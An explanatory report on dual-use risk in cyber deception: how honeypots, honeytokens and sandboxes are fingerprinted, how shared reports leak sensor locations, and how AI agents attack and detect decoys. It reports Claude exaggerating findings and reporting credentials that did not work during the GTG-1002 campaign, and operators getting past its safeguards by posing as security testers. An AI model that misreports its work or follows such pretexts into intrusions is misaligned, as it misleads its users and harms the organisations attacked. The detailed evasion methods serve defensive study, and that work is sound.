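# Can defensive AI teach attackers? Dual-use risk in cyber deception systems and security training data

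## What are deception systems, and how could they help an attacker?

Cyber deception is a computer defence that plants false systems, data or signals to detect, study or mislead intruders. A defender might add a server that nobody has reason to use, or leave a password in a file where only someone snooping would find it. Such products sell for a total of about $2.7 billion a year, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who wrote about detecting AI-run attacks for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. Defenders also use AI to run decoys and interpret what they catch.

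The same work may also help attackers. A tool, dataset or skill is dual use when it serves both defence and attack. Almost everything in computer security is arguably dual use, so assessing the risk also requires knowing how much the work helps an attacker, how it does so, and whether anyone has seen this happen.

A decoy is any planted false asset. A honeypot is a decoy computer or service with no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspect and false alarms are very rare. On an ordinary server, an analyst has to pick the intruder's actions out of many innocent ones.

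Honeypots range from simple emulations to full systems. A simple, or low-interaction, honeypot is a program that imitates the outside of a service, perhaps with a login prompt and a few stock replies. A full, or high-interaction, honeypot is generally a real machine where an intruder can log in and run programs under observation. According to *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), emulations are cheap and safe but soon run out of convincing replies, while real machines cost more and may give the intruder a foothold if their isolation fails. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate running costs of $13,000 to $14,000 a year for T-Pot, a free bundle of more than 20 simple honeypots, and $61,000 to $120,000 for a single self-built, high-interaction Linux honeypot. Since late 2022, researchers have tried to avoid this trade-off by using large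 language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, to generate the fake machine's replies. Bridges and colleagues find only incremental progress in real deployments.

A honeytoken, also called a canary, is a smaller decoy made of data, such as a fake password or key, that raises an alert when someone uses it. Honeytokens are hard to recognize because an intruder cannot test whether a key is real without using it. The software company Grafana Labs caught an attack this way. The intruder exploited a weakness in an automated step of the company's software development, then tried to verify some stolen cloud keys, and a canary among them immediately raised an alert.

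Defenders have used deception since at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The Honeynet Project, which made such deception a research programme, began around 1999, as Zeltser recounts in *Reflections Upon Deception-Based Security Tactics*. Companies were slow to adopt it because of the support costs and the risk of drawing attackers onto working networks. Zeltser notes that defenders now also place decoy services in the configurations of AI agents.

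### One intruder's path through a decoy

Suppose an intruder has bought an accounts clerk's password and used it to enter a manufacturer's network. The intruder finds a server whose name suggests old payroll backups, and the clerk's password works there too. The server holds folders with plausible dates, some spreadsheets, and a settings file that contains a key to the company's cloud storage. The intruder copies the key, uploads a small program to search for more, and leaves. That evening, the intruder tries the key from a rented machine abroad, but it does not work.

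The server was a honeypot and the key was a honeytoken. The honeypot recorded the network connection, the login, every command in order and a copy of the uploaded program. The honeytoken produced a record of when someone tried it and from what address. Telemetry is the data that defensive systems collect, such as logs, alerts and captured files.

An alert goes to whoever is on duty, who may have too many to review. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security centres received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed. A decoy's alert should be reviewed before others because it is so seldom false. An analyst or a program then extracts what other defenders could use: the intruder's address, a checksum that identifies the uploaded program, and the order of the intruder's actions. Telemetry and analysis become threat intelligence once someone turns them into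 shared reports, blocklists or signatures (patterns that detection software looks for).

Amazon runs this step through MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of sensors that pose as hundreds of different services. When an attacker delivers a malicious program to a sensor, Amazon runs the program in isolation to see what it does, and within 30 minutes the system can turn the findings into protective rules for Amazon's security products. Amazon also shares findings with government agencies, internet providers and the registrars that sell domain names.

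The same records may be reused months later as training data. CyberAlly, an experimental assistant for security analysts, was trained on two years of incident records. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an exercise in which it helped cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. But Bridges and colleagues say that automatically producing threat intelligence from honeypot logs is only at the proof-of-concept stage, mainly because large, labelled training sets are lacking.

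At each stop along the way, different people can read the record and different people can shape it:

| Stage | Who can read it | Who can put something into it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Anyone who reaches it | The defender, and the intruder by adding or changing files |
| Log | The defender's security staff, and the supplier if it hosts the logs | The intruder, whose actions supply most of the content |
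| Alert | Staff on duty, or an AI system that sorts alerts | The intruder, by choosing what to touch and how often |
| Shared report or blocklist | Members of the sharing group, or everyone if it is public | Every contributor, and anyone who attacks a contributor's decoys |
| Training set | Its owner, or everyone after publication | Everyone upstream, and whoever labels the examples |
| Trained model | Its users, through its answers; anyone with a copy, more fully | Whoever trains or adapts it |

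Deception systems are unusual defences because they are designed to take input from attackers, and their output is more useful when widely shared. A honeypot that ignored what intruders did would be pointless, and a blocklist protects only the companies that use it.

### Leakage, data and transfer

Leakage occurs when a deployment reveals its own decoys and sensors. The intruder at the payroll server might have noticed that no file had changed since installation, or that the server answered an unusual request in a way no real one would. A detail that distinguishes a honeypot from a real server is called a fingerprint. Bridges and colleagues note that scripts for spotting common honeypots already exist. AI could spread these tricks faster than people do. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that once a popular attack framework includes a check for decoys, every operator of that framework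 has it immediately, whereas people pass on their skills slowly.

Some leaks help the defender. An intruder who knows only that decoys may be present has a reason to slow down, try easy and familiar methods first, and hold back a valuable secret technique until the target looks genuine. Leaks start to harm the defender when they show the intruder which machines are decoys.

A researcher can show that attackers could learn to recognize honeypots by running a detection method on known honeypots and known real servers and counting the errors. Showing that attackers have learned to do so requires evidence from real intrusions, such as a captured tool that checks for decoys or a log of an intruder who ran such a check and then left. A honeypot that records no activity isn't enough evidence, because attackers may have recognized it and stayed away or never found it.

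An attacker can exploit data in two different ways, one of which is to corrupt it. An intruder who suspects that a system is a honeypot can feed it false information. If that information reaches a training set, the intruder has poisoned the data, which means placing false or crafted examples where a model will learn from them. A convincing experiment has to trace the false information through collection, filtering and labelling, and then show that it changes how the finished model behaves. Evidence from the field would be a security model in actual use that failed because of examples an attacker had planted.

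Palo Alto Networks, a security company, describes a similar case in which attackers fed honeypots the domain names of legitimate security firms, and other operators then blocked those firms. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite the case as a warning for decoys aimed at AI. It is evidence that attackers have put false information into shared threat intelligence. However, the false information corrupted blocking decisions, and a trained model might be easier or harder to fool.

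Attackers could also reuse the data that deception systems collect. A good honeypot log records an intrusion step by step, and anyone who obtains it could train an attacking model on it. Researchers could test how much this helps by training two copies of one model, one with the logs and one without, and comparing them on attack tasks. To show that criminals had trained a model this way, an investigator would need to obtain the model and trace its training data. The shortage of labelled honeypot data that hinders defenders presumably limits attackers too.

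Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. The worry is that a model trained to recognise, explain or repair weaknesses also becomes better at exploiting them, which could happen without a leak or tampering. A model's being good at both jobs is poor evidence of transfer, since a more capable model would do most things better. A proper test measures the same model's attacking skill before and after purely defensive training, preferably alongside a copy that received an equal amount of unrelated training. Field evidence is hardest to get for this route because nobody can tell from a successful break-in which part of the model's training was responsible.

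### Attackers who already use AI

Leakage and corrupted data would be problems even if every intruder were human, but some intruders now use LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it carry out a task in steps, such as scanning a network, reading the result, and choosing the next move.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known early case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators split the work into small jobs that each looked routine,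 and told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Most of their toolkit was ordinary open-source software for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. Mittelsteadt and colleagues object that Anthropic did not substantiate the attribution to China, define how it measured the percentage, or say whether the figure includes the human effort of building the attack system. The campaign itself is not in doubt, but their complaint is fair, and the percentage is best read as "most of the hands-on work".

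Claude also exaggerated. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check every result. Anthropic mentions no decoys in the case, but checking a stolen credential means using it, which would set off an alert if the credential were a honeytoken.

Decoys had caught very few AI agents by early 2026. Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, runs a honeypot designed to recognise them. By then the honeypot had logged more than 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible agents, three of them confirmed. It mostly records opportunistic scanning of low-value targets and misses attacks in which AI only assists a person, so the count is weak evidence about campaigns like GTG-1002.

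Within months, anyone could download an agent system built for intrusion. In July 2026, a developer under the name "Autumn-27" released ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing system. The user states a goal in plain language and a team of agents pursues it. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX contains no model of its own and connects to outside ones, most often cheap Chinese models.

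On 21 October 2026, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) tied ARTEX to Storm-0940, a hacking group that Microsoft regards as aligned with the Chinese government. The group had attacked ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, and used credentials stolen from the company's backup service to try to enter its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. Greig (2026), citing Microsoft in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that in several cases the group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. At that speed, an alert that an analyst reads the next morning is of little use.

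The FBI writes that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's separate space within Microsoft's cloud), but these are better understood as places the attackers tried to get into than as places they got into. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying the group could "reach" that many tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, and Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes attempted sign-ins. Microsoft also said that most of the targeting failed, and it counted more than 111,000 failed log-ons on 11 October alone.

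Groups other than Storm-0940 also abused ARTEX. A month later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused the tool and described them as speeding up methods they already used. ARTEX is one of the field's clearest cases of dual use. Its developer said that it was "originally designed for learning and research purposes" and withdrew it on 8 October, after reports of its use against South Korean banks. The withdrawal had little effect because copies, modified versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

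One item in the FBI's list of observed ARTEX activity is directly relevant to leakage. After breaking in, the agents checked which Windows machines ran a particular company's monitoring software, to find the ones that did not. The attackers learned the layout of a defence during a real intrusion, although they mapped its sensors rather than its decoys.

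## How do decoys give themselves away?

A simple honeypot imitates a server, but an intruder can send it almost anything, and its developer can prepare for only some of that. It may answer the rest incorrectly, with the same response every time, or at the wrong speed. Bridges and colleagues note that even a high-interaction honeypot may give itself away if an intruder notices a firewall that keeps it from attacking other machines.

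Many of the wrong answers come from borrowed code. Developers of simple honeypots usually build on a ready-made networking library, which was never meant to match a particular real server in every detail. *Bitter Harvest* (Vetterl and Clayton, 2018) gives an example from SSH, the usual method of logging in to a remote machine. SSH programs add filler to their messages to reach a suitable length, and the published standard recommends random filler. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH server, had stopped randomising the filler in one early, unencrypted message because random filler gave no security benefit there. The library behind Kippo and Cowrie, two popular SSH honeypots, still followed the standard and randomised it, and this difference from OpenSSH gave the honeypots away.

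Every copy of a honeypot version shares any flaw that marks it as a decoy. An intruder can download a free honeypot, compare it with a real server, and then recognise the copies that other people run.

### Common fingerprints

Protocol errors like the one in SSH are especially useful to an intruder because they show up before login. The intruder never sees the files behind the login, however realistic they may be.

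Attackers can recognize other honeypots by their default content. Open-source honeypots come with the same welcome messages, user accounts and files, and many operators leave these unchanged. Morishita and colleagues wrote 20 signatures for default replies and found more than 19,000 honeypots that matched, according to Bridges and colleagues. Some honeypots also show a fixed list of running programs, while the list on a real machine changes from second to second. Operators can fix much of this. In tests on Cowrie, changing the messages, files and services made it significantly harder to detect.

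Timing is harder to fix. Software that simulates a machine often takes longer to reply than the machine would. Some delays in Honeyd, an early program that simulated whole networks, differed from those of real systems by a factor of about ten. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a study of AI attackers that know honeypot fingerprints, cites work that separated industrial honeypots from real devices by response times alone.

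A decoy's configuration can be implausible even when every reply it sends is correct. A decoy that imitates a smart device may run several databases at once, or have too little memory for that device.

Some honeypots also report success for actions they have not performed. Ullrich's *More Honeypot Fingerprinting Scans* (2026) explains that Cowrie appears to install any software an intruder requests, and that attackers have tried this with bogus packages. A real machine would fail to install them.

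Hosting details can expose a decoy or link it to others. A cloud company's address is normal for a web server but odd for a petrol station's tank gauge, and Vetterl and Clayton found most of their honeypots at well-known cloud providers. They also found that operators reused SSH host keys, which identify a machine cryptographically and should be unique to it. In their first scan, 1,006 honeypots shared 71 keys, so an intruder who recognised one honeypot could find others by searching for its key. At 714 addresses, operators ran an SSH honeypot and a web honeypot side by side, so either could expose the other.

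Most of these details can have innocent explanations. A slow reply may only mean that the server is busy. Some detection systems therefore combine many clues in a machine-learning classifier, which can produce a confident answer even when each clue alone is weak.

### Counting honeypots from outside

Vetterl and Clayton showed that an outsider could detect honeypots from protocol errors alone. They studied nine honeypot programs that imitate SSH, Telnet (an older remote login protocol) or web servers. For each protocol, they sent many slightly different messages to real servers and honeypots in their laboratory and measured how similar the replies were. The SSH comparison used about 158 million messages. No honeypot matched a real server on every message. They then chose the message that drew the most distinctive replies and sent it to responsive machines across 78% of the internet's main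 address space.

By January 2018, Vetterl and Clayton had found 7,605 honeypots at 6,125 addresses, of which 2,779 were for SSH, 1,166 for Telnet and 3,660 for the web. For SSH, one message was enough to classify machines with an equal error rate of 1.83%, meaning that the test missed 1.83% of honeypots and wrongly flagged 1.83% of real servers. Because there is no public list of honeypots, they measured the error against their own closer analysis of the same replies, which would not reveal a mistake common to both. They argue that real attackers would probably accept more false alarms, since skipping a few real targets does them less harm than touching a honeypot.

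The test left no meaningful entries in the honeypots' logs, so the operators would not have known about it. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had classed all the honeypots as real systems.

These figures are now old. A follow-up, *Counting Outdated Honeypots* (Vetterl, Clayton and Walden, 2019), again found thousands of SSH honeypots in scans over a year. Srinivasa and colleagues (2023) combined several kinds of test into a multistage framework, which also covered nine honeypot programs, and found more than 21,000. The studies looked for different programs with different tests, so the nearly threefold rise in the count does not measure growth in the number of honeypots. The tests also work only on simple and medium-interaction honeypots, so none of these counts includes every honeypot.

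A more recent estimate covers industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and factory machinery. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a census of roughly 150,000 that appeared to be exposed to the internet, about one in five of which seemed to be a honeypot or otherwise anomalous. If all the anomalous systems were honeypots, an attacker who contacted five systems at random would have about a two-in-three chance of reaching at least one honeypot. But the estimate was possible only because many of these decoys are recognisable, and an attacker with the same tests could avoid them.

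Attackers do run such tests. Bridges and colleagues describe a case from 2004 in which spammers used a tool called Honeypot Hunter to check machines they wanted to send mail through. The tool sent each machine a request to connect back to the spammer. If the machine reported success but no connection arrived, it was a honeypot. Ullrich reported new fingerprinting scans as recently as April 2026. It is much less clear how many intruders check for honeypots or how often the check changes what they do.

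### Why a fix leaves old honeypots exposed

When someone publishes a fingerprint, the honeypot's developers can change the software so that the test no longer works, but operators then have to update every deployment. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the fingerprint stays useful against everyone who has not installed the new version. An attacker who has learned the test once can keep using it on those deployments.

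Many defenders are slow to update their honeypots. Vetterl and Clayton found that 27% of the SSH honeypots had not been updated for at least 31 months. These were the 758 machines running Kippo, whose developer had stopped work on it in 2015 and recommended Cowrie instead. Of these, 546 still had a flaw disclosed in May 2014, 44 months before the scan. Cowrie was still being actively developed, but only 53% of its deployments included improvements from seven months earlier.

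One reason, judging by the shared host keys, is that operators probably copy a whole installation from machine to machine and then leave it alone. They also get little warning that anything is wrong, since a honeypot that attackers are avoiding may just look quiet.

An old honeypot can be used to attack other machines, which is worse than recording nothing. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a flaw in Cowrie versions before 2.9.0 that lets an intruder make the honeypot send unlimited traffic to third parties. Someone who can recognise Cowrie from outside can look for honeypots to abuse in this way.

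Updating the software may also come too late. If attackers have already put a honeypot's address on a list, the operator has to move it to a new address and perhaps a new hosting company.

Vetterl and Clayton told the developers about the flaws before publishing, and the replies help explain why so many remained. By June 2018, Cowrie's developer had fixed one issue, the filler. The developers of the SSH library said they had never promised to match OpenSSH byte for byte. The developer of two web honeypots agreed that a proper fix would need a redesign. The makers of MTPot, a Telnet honeypot, accepted the findings as vulnerabilities but said their product still did its job of catching Mirai, malicious software that takes over household devices. Mirai did not check for honeypots. Their position is reasonable for a honeypot that collects mass-produced attacks, but it doesn't help against an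 intruder who does check.

Vetterl and Clayton's remedy was to modify OpenSSH to work with Cowrie, so that the real server's code, rather than an imitation, would handle the connection. This removes the protocol differences, but fake files or missing functions behind the login can still give the honeypot away.

Defenders can also use a published fingerprint, because a test unusual enough to expose a honeypot may also reveal the person sending it. *Detecting Honeypot Scanners*, from the decoy vendor Thinkst, describes how the company's decoys recognise the tests sent by a tool called honeydet and raise an alert. The intruder may still learn that the machine is a decoy, but the defender learns that an intruder is there. That may be most of what a defender wants from a decoy inside a company's network. Researchers who need to watch a long attack lose much more when an intruder identifies their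 honeypot.

### Recognising a honeytoken without using it

A honeytoken has fewer details to get wrong. A decoy key for Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), can be a real key with no permissions, so an attacker normally can't tell it is a decoy without using it. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) argues that recognizing a token matters only if an attacker can do it without setting the token off.

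For a time, attackers could check whether an Amazon key was a decoy without alerting Thinkst, which monitors its decoy keys through Amazon's request logs. Amazon did not log a few kinds of request that returned an error with details of the key's account. By 2022 Thinkst knew of no remaining requests of this kind, but Amazon kept adding services that might bring the problem back. Thinkst therefore began to check a separate Amazon report of when each key was last used. The report can be up to four hours late and omits the attacker's address, but it covers uses that the logs miss.

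That protection still depended on the attacker using the key. In October 2023, the researcher Tal Be'ery published a way to work out from an AWS key's identifier which account had issued it, without contacting Amazon. Ayrey (2024), in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off*, applied this to Thinkst's free tokens. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, makes TruffleHog, an open-source tool that searches for exposed credentials. From about 500 tokens in public code, Ayrey identified about half a dozen issuing accounts. TruffleHog could then recognise any key from those accounts as a decoy without sending a request.

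Those tokens had failed by the standard Thinkst set in 2022. The backup report did not help, because it records only use, and the tokens had not been used. But the method could miss older tokens from other accounts, and Ayrey deliberately left out the accounts behind Thinkst's paid products.

Ayrey published the method partly to help defenders, who had been setting off their own decoys when they scanned their systems with TruffleHog. The new feature stopped that. Ayrey was also confident that attackers would have found the method independently. That is probably true of skilled attackers, but the free tool also gave the method to people who would never have worked it out.

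The difference between free and paid tokens mattered in the Grafana Labs break-in of April 2025. According to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025), the intruder checked the stolen keys with TruffleHog. Grafana had switched to Thinkst's paid service, partly because its tokens were harder to detect, so TruffleHog did not recognise the decoy and tested it with Amazon. TruffleHog would have recognised a free token without setting off an alert.

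The Grafana case also makes alerts harder to handle. Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that the company marks some alerts, including those from TruffleHog, with a note that the activity does not look like a full-blown attack. Legitimate scans do set off tokens, but Grafana's intruder also used TruffleHog, so someone should still investigate these alerts.

Even a token from an unlisted account may look out of place. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* points out that an attacker can check whether a key's account matches the other accounts the victim uses. A permanent key among many temporary ones may also stand out on an engineer's laptop. Tracebit, which competes with Thinkst, suggests that companies issue decoy keys from their own accounts.

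Thinkst now offers something similar for other kinds of decoy. *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a service that places decoy databases, storage and secrets in the customer's own AWS account. Google's Gemini model suggests names that resemble those of the customer's real assets. Thinkst calls this feature "a fun challenge" and does not think that decoys generally need to blend in this well.

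Honeytokens are dual use. Dark Reading's *Credential canaries create minefield for attackers* reports that attackers have begun using them to learn when defenders are analysing their malware.

### Do honeypots run by language models leak less?

A language model can remove some of the older signs of a decoy by generating different files for each deployment and giving sensible replies to requests that no developer foresaw. But Bridges and colleagues point out that it cannot hide the underlying network software or reproduce the timing of a real machine. It also cannot carry out the actions it describes. Its output may show a successful download, but an attacker who controls the download server can see that no connection arrived.

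A language model that writes a decoy's replies can also give it away by contradicting an earlier answer or taking too long to write a new one. In one early study, five computer science students judged more than 1,400 replies by GPT-3.5 and found only 52% of them convincing. That model is long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with AI agents as the attackers. They set a specific goal for each of 16 web applications, such as changing an administrator's password. The agent attacked a honeypot that imitated the application, but it could also report that it had found a honeypot and leave. In the honeypot, a thin server program handled the connection and a language model wrote only the replies, which avoided the protocol errors that Vetterl and Clayton had found.

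Two control tasks made the results easier to interpret. In the first, the same agents attacked real versions of the applications, some secure and some vulnerable. This showed whether they were competent attackers and how often they mistook a real application for a honeypot. In the second, a test suite sent ordinary requests to the honeypots to check how faithfully they imitated the applications.

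The language-model honeypots received an average of 78.5 requests per session, compared with 30.7 for simple rule-based honeypots. The agents identified the rule-based honeypots in the overwhelming majority of sessions, but reported the language-model ones in an average of only 24%. One agent, Gemini CLI, reported honeypots far more often, but it also mistook real applications for honeypots, so its judgements are unreliable.

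The replies were slow. Median delays ranged from 3.3 to 13.7 seconds, depending on the model, and the agents repeatedly cited delays as evidence of a honeypot. They also cited replies that contradicted earlier ones. Vero and colleagues tried several ways to speed things up, including a faster model called DiffusionGemma and a cache of replies from earlier sessions. They tested these against Gemini CLI, so the detection rates below are useful mainly for comparison with each other:

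| Honeypot | Sessions in which the agent reported a honeypot | Ordinary tests passed | Delay | Requests per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 97% | 2.5 seconds | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with cache | 59% | 81% | 2.5 seconds | 77.0 |
| DiffusionGemma | 50% | 89% | 0.6 seconds | 82.2 |
| DiffusionGemma with cache | 79% | 81% | 0.2 seconds | 78.8 |
| Trapster, an existing AI honeypot | 99% | 11% | 0.5 seconds | 44.1 |

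The agent reported the honeypot that replied in 0.2 seconds about twice as often as the one that took 2.5 seconds. Speed evidently cannot make up for wrong or inconsistent replies. Caching may make inconsistency worse, since a reply saved from another session can conflict with what the attacker has already seen. Trapster did poorly partly because it passes only the web address of each request to its model and was not designed to imitate a detailed application.

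Extra instructions made the honeypots easier to detect. When Vero and colleagues told the model to convince the attacker that the application was secure, sessions grew to 101.9 requests, but detection rose from 24% to 45%. When they also told it to try prompt injection (planting text that another model may read as an instruction), detection rose to 50% and sessions shrank to 49.1 requests. The honeypots inserted such text even into replies to harmless test requests, where a real application would never put it.

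Honeyval is good evidence that a language model can improve on a simple rule-based web honeypot, but weaker evidence that the result would fool a determined attacker. The test included no human attackers. The AI agents it used knew that honeypots were possible, but nobody had taught them specific fingerprints. They ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models may be better at spotting inconsistencies.

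The test bench is dual use as well. Anyone who wants to train or tune a honeypot detector needs examples of both real and fake systems, and a score that counts misses and false alarms. Honeyval provides these as open-source software. Vero and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the detection rate to improve an agent, although they report no case of it. Bridges and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Beekeeper, a system that uses a language model to find what makes a honeypot unconvincing. Its developers wanted to repair honeypots, but an attacker's model could run the same analysis to recognise them.

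## What do shared telemetry and detector verdicts reveal?

The reports, blocklists and verdicts that defenders produce using a honeypot's data can expose it, even if it imitates a real server perfectly. If an output depends on something the defender is hiding, an outsider can vary the input, watch how the output changes and infer what is hidden. Each answer may reveal very little, but a yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so the answers to 31 well-chosen questions are enough to pick one internet address out of 2.1 billion. With more detailed outputs, the outsider needs fewer questions.

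### Finding sensors through public reports

The SANS Internet Storm Center collects firewall logs from volunteers and publishes statistics that help others notice new attacks. In 2005 about 2,000 organisations contributed, and their sensors covered nearly 690,000 addresses. The centre kept the addresses secret because an attacker who knew them could avoid them or flood them with false activity. *Mapping Internet Sensors With Probe Response Attacks* (Bethencourt, Franklin and Vernon, 2005) showed that the published statistics were enough to recover the addresses.

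In a probe-response attack, the attacker sends a connection attempt to an address and checks whether the attempt appears in the next report. Contributors sent their logs about once an hour, so the attacker would have to allow two hours for each address. Testing 2.1 billion addresses one by one would take about 480,000 years.

An attacker could test many addresses at once because the centre's reports counted activity separately for each port, the number in a connection request that indicates which service the sender wants. Of the 65,536 ports, about 19,000 usually drew no more than ten reports a day. The attacker could therefore test each block of addresses on a different quiet port, then use a single report to see which blocks contained sensors. The attacker would then discard the blocks without sensors, divide the others into smaller ones and repeat the process.

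Suppose there is one sensor and the attacker has 1,000 usable ports. The first report narrows 2.1 billion addresses to 2.1 million, the second to 2,100, and the third to two or three, and the fourth identifies the sensor. The real network was harder to map because its sensors were scattered, so the attacker had many blocks to divide and fewer ports for each. The reports included the number of addresses that had seen activity, which saved some work. If a block held five sensors and the attacker had found all five in one part of it, the rest had to be empty.

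Bethencourt and colleagues simulated the attack on the centre's actual set of addresses. With an upload speed of 1.5 megabits per second, roughly that of a dozen home cable modems at the time, finding every sensor took almost 34 days and 440 gigabytes of traffic. It took four days and 16 hours at 38 megabits per second, and just under three days at 384. The last increase helped much less because the attacker still had to wait for each report.

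An attacker who only wants to avoid the sensors can use a less accurate list of their addresses. In one simulation, accepting 3.5 million false positives cut the attack time at 38 megabits per second from 112 hours to 78. Avoiding every address on that list would rule out only about 0.2% of possible targets. An attacker who wants to flood the sensors with false activity doesn't need to find all of them. The slowest attack took less than half as long when it could miss about a quarter of the sensors.

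These were simulations, but *Vulnerabilities of Passive Internet Threat Monitors*, from the same conference, describes how Shinoda, Ikai and Itoh located real sensors. Public documents suggested that one monitoring network had a sensor in one of four small address blocks. The researchers sent traffic to a different block each hour. Four hours later, the network's public graph showed a spike that matched one of the blocks, and they saw another spike when they repeated the test the next day. They then used a more detailed report from the same network to find the sensor's full address. For some networks, they located most of the sensors.

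A mapped network is difficult to repair. Contributors can't easily change their addresses, and the operator can't easily find thousands of new volunteers.

### Why hiding the addresses is not enough

The attack worked even though the Storm Center's reports did not contain the sensors' addresses. An attacker can use any other detail that they control and later see in a report as a label, including the time, the sender's address or the length of a message.

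Disguising these details may not help either. Some organisations share hashes, which are hard-to-reverse scrambled versions of the data. But an attacker who sent the original traffic knows what it contained, and can hash possible values and look for a match.

Other systems use a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that can be used to check whether an item belongs to it, but that sometimes produces false matches. With an error rate of 0.1%, checking 2.1 billion addresses would produce about two million of them. These offer little protection if the attacker can probe the matches again, because only about 2,000 false ones would remain after the second round, about two after the third, and probably none after the fourth.

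The main remedies all make the reports less useful:

| Remedy | Effect on the attacker | Cost to legitimate readers |
|---|---|---|
| Give reports only to trusted members | Removes the public source of answers | Few people benefit |
| Publish only lists of the most common activity | Leaves too little information for a fast attack | Smaller attacks do not appear |
| Charge for each report, in money or effort | Makes repeated checks expensive | Frequent readers pay too |
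| Randomly discard four out of five log entries | Requires about 20 times as much traffic to miss only 1% of sensors | Small attacks may disappear from the record |
| Delay publication | Slows an attack that needs several rounds | Warnings arrive late |
| Encrypt a field, such as the sender's address | Stops the attacker from using that field as a label | Readers can't use it either |

Bethencourt and colleagues argue that random discarding has an advantage over publishing only the most common activity, because an attacker can stay off a top-ten list by keeping quiet but can't be sure of staying out of a random sample. Shinoda and colleagues also suggest moving sensors to distant addresses, which would make an attacker's earlier findings obsolete. However, the results might then change because the sensors moved rather than because attacks changed.

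Restricting reports to members works only if no member is an attacker. Symantec's DeepSight network gave customers detailed reports on their own logs, including how many other customers had seen the same event. Bethencourt and colleagues worked out that an attacker who joined as a customer could map the network in a single round. Delaying the reports would not stop this, because the attacker would need to wait only once.

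The 2005 timings are a poor guide to how long this would take today. Scanning most of the internet is now routine, as Vetterl and Clayton's honeypot census showed, and defenders share their findings faster. Amazon's MadPot, for instance, is fast enough to make a simple test possible in principle. An attacker could contact a suspected decoy from an unused address and soon see whether Amazon's products began to block that address. Each test might use up an address, though, and the attacker would have to rule out other reasons for the block.

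### Leaks from malware sandboxes

A malware sandbox is an isolated system in which defenders run a suspicious program to see what it does. Malware that detects a sandbox can behave harmlessly there and attack only when it reaches a real computer. Anyone who can submit programs for analysis can use one to collect information about the sandbox.

In *SandPrint*, Yokoyama, Ishii and colleagues built a Windows program that collected 24 kinds of detail about the machine it ran on, such as the amount of memory and the installation date. Over two weeks in January 2016, they submitted it to 20 malware analysis services. They received 2,666 reports, which they grouped by similarity into 76 sandboxes. Most of these sandboxes did not belong to the chosen services, which had passed the program on to other organisations, as they do with real malware. Threat sharing among defenders therefore gave the researchers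 access to sandboxes they had never contacted.

They then trained a classifier to tell sandboxes from ordinary computers. It was 98% accurate using memory size alone and 100% accurate using the combined details. Sandboxes were easy to recognise because their operators ran many small ones on the same hardware, restored them from old snapshots and never used them for normal work. An operator could give each sandbox more memory, but could then analyse fewer programs on the same hardware.

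The classifier also worked on products it had not been trained on. Three vendors' commercial security appliances ran suspicious files in sandboxes with no outside network access, so the program could not send its measurements out. Yokoyama and colleagues instead had it write them into the analysis report that the appliance produced for its owner. The classifier correctly identified all 40 reports as coming from sandboxes. The test covered only three products and used only 50 ordinary computers for comparison, so the method could still fail in other cases. The exact accuracy is also out of date, because more than half of the sandboxes whose operating system was known ran Windows XP. The more lasting result is that an attacker could practise on public sandboxes and then evade private ones.

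Consumer antivirus programs return much less information. Many run a suspicious file briefly in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, and then report only the name of any malware they find. *AVLeak* (Blackthorne, Bulazel and colleagues, 2016) used those names to read information from inside the emulator.

Earlier researchers had learned about the emulator one yes-or-no question at a time. Their test file behaved like known malware if some detail of the emulator had a particular value, and harmlessly otherwise, so each scan gave one bit of information. Blackthorne and colleagues instead assigned a different piece of known malware to each of the 256 possible values of a byte. They could then read the value from the malware name in a single verdict, rather than running at least eight yes-or-no scans. One of the four products they tested could report 30 detections in a scan, so it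 could leak 30 bytes at a time.

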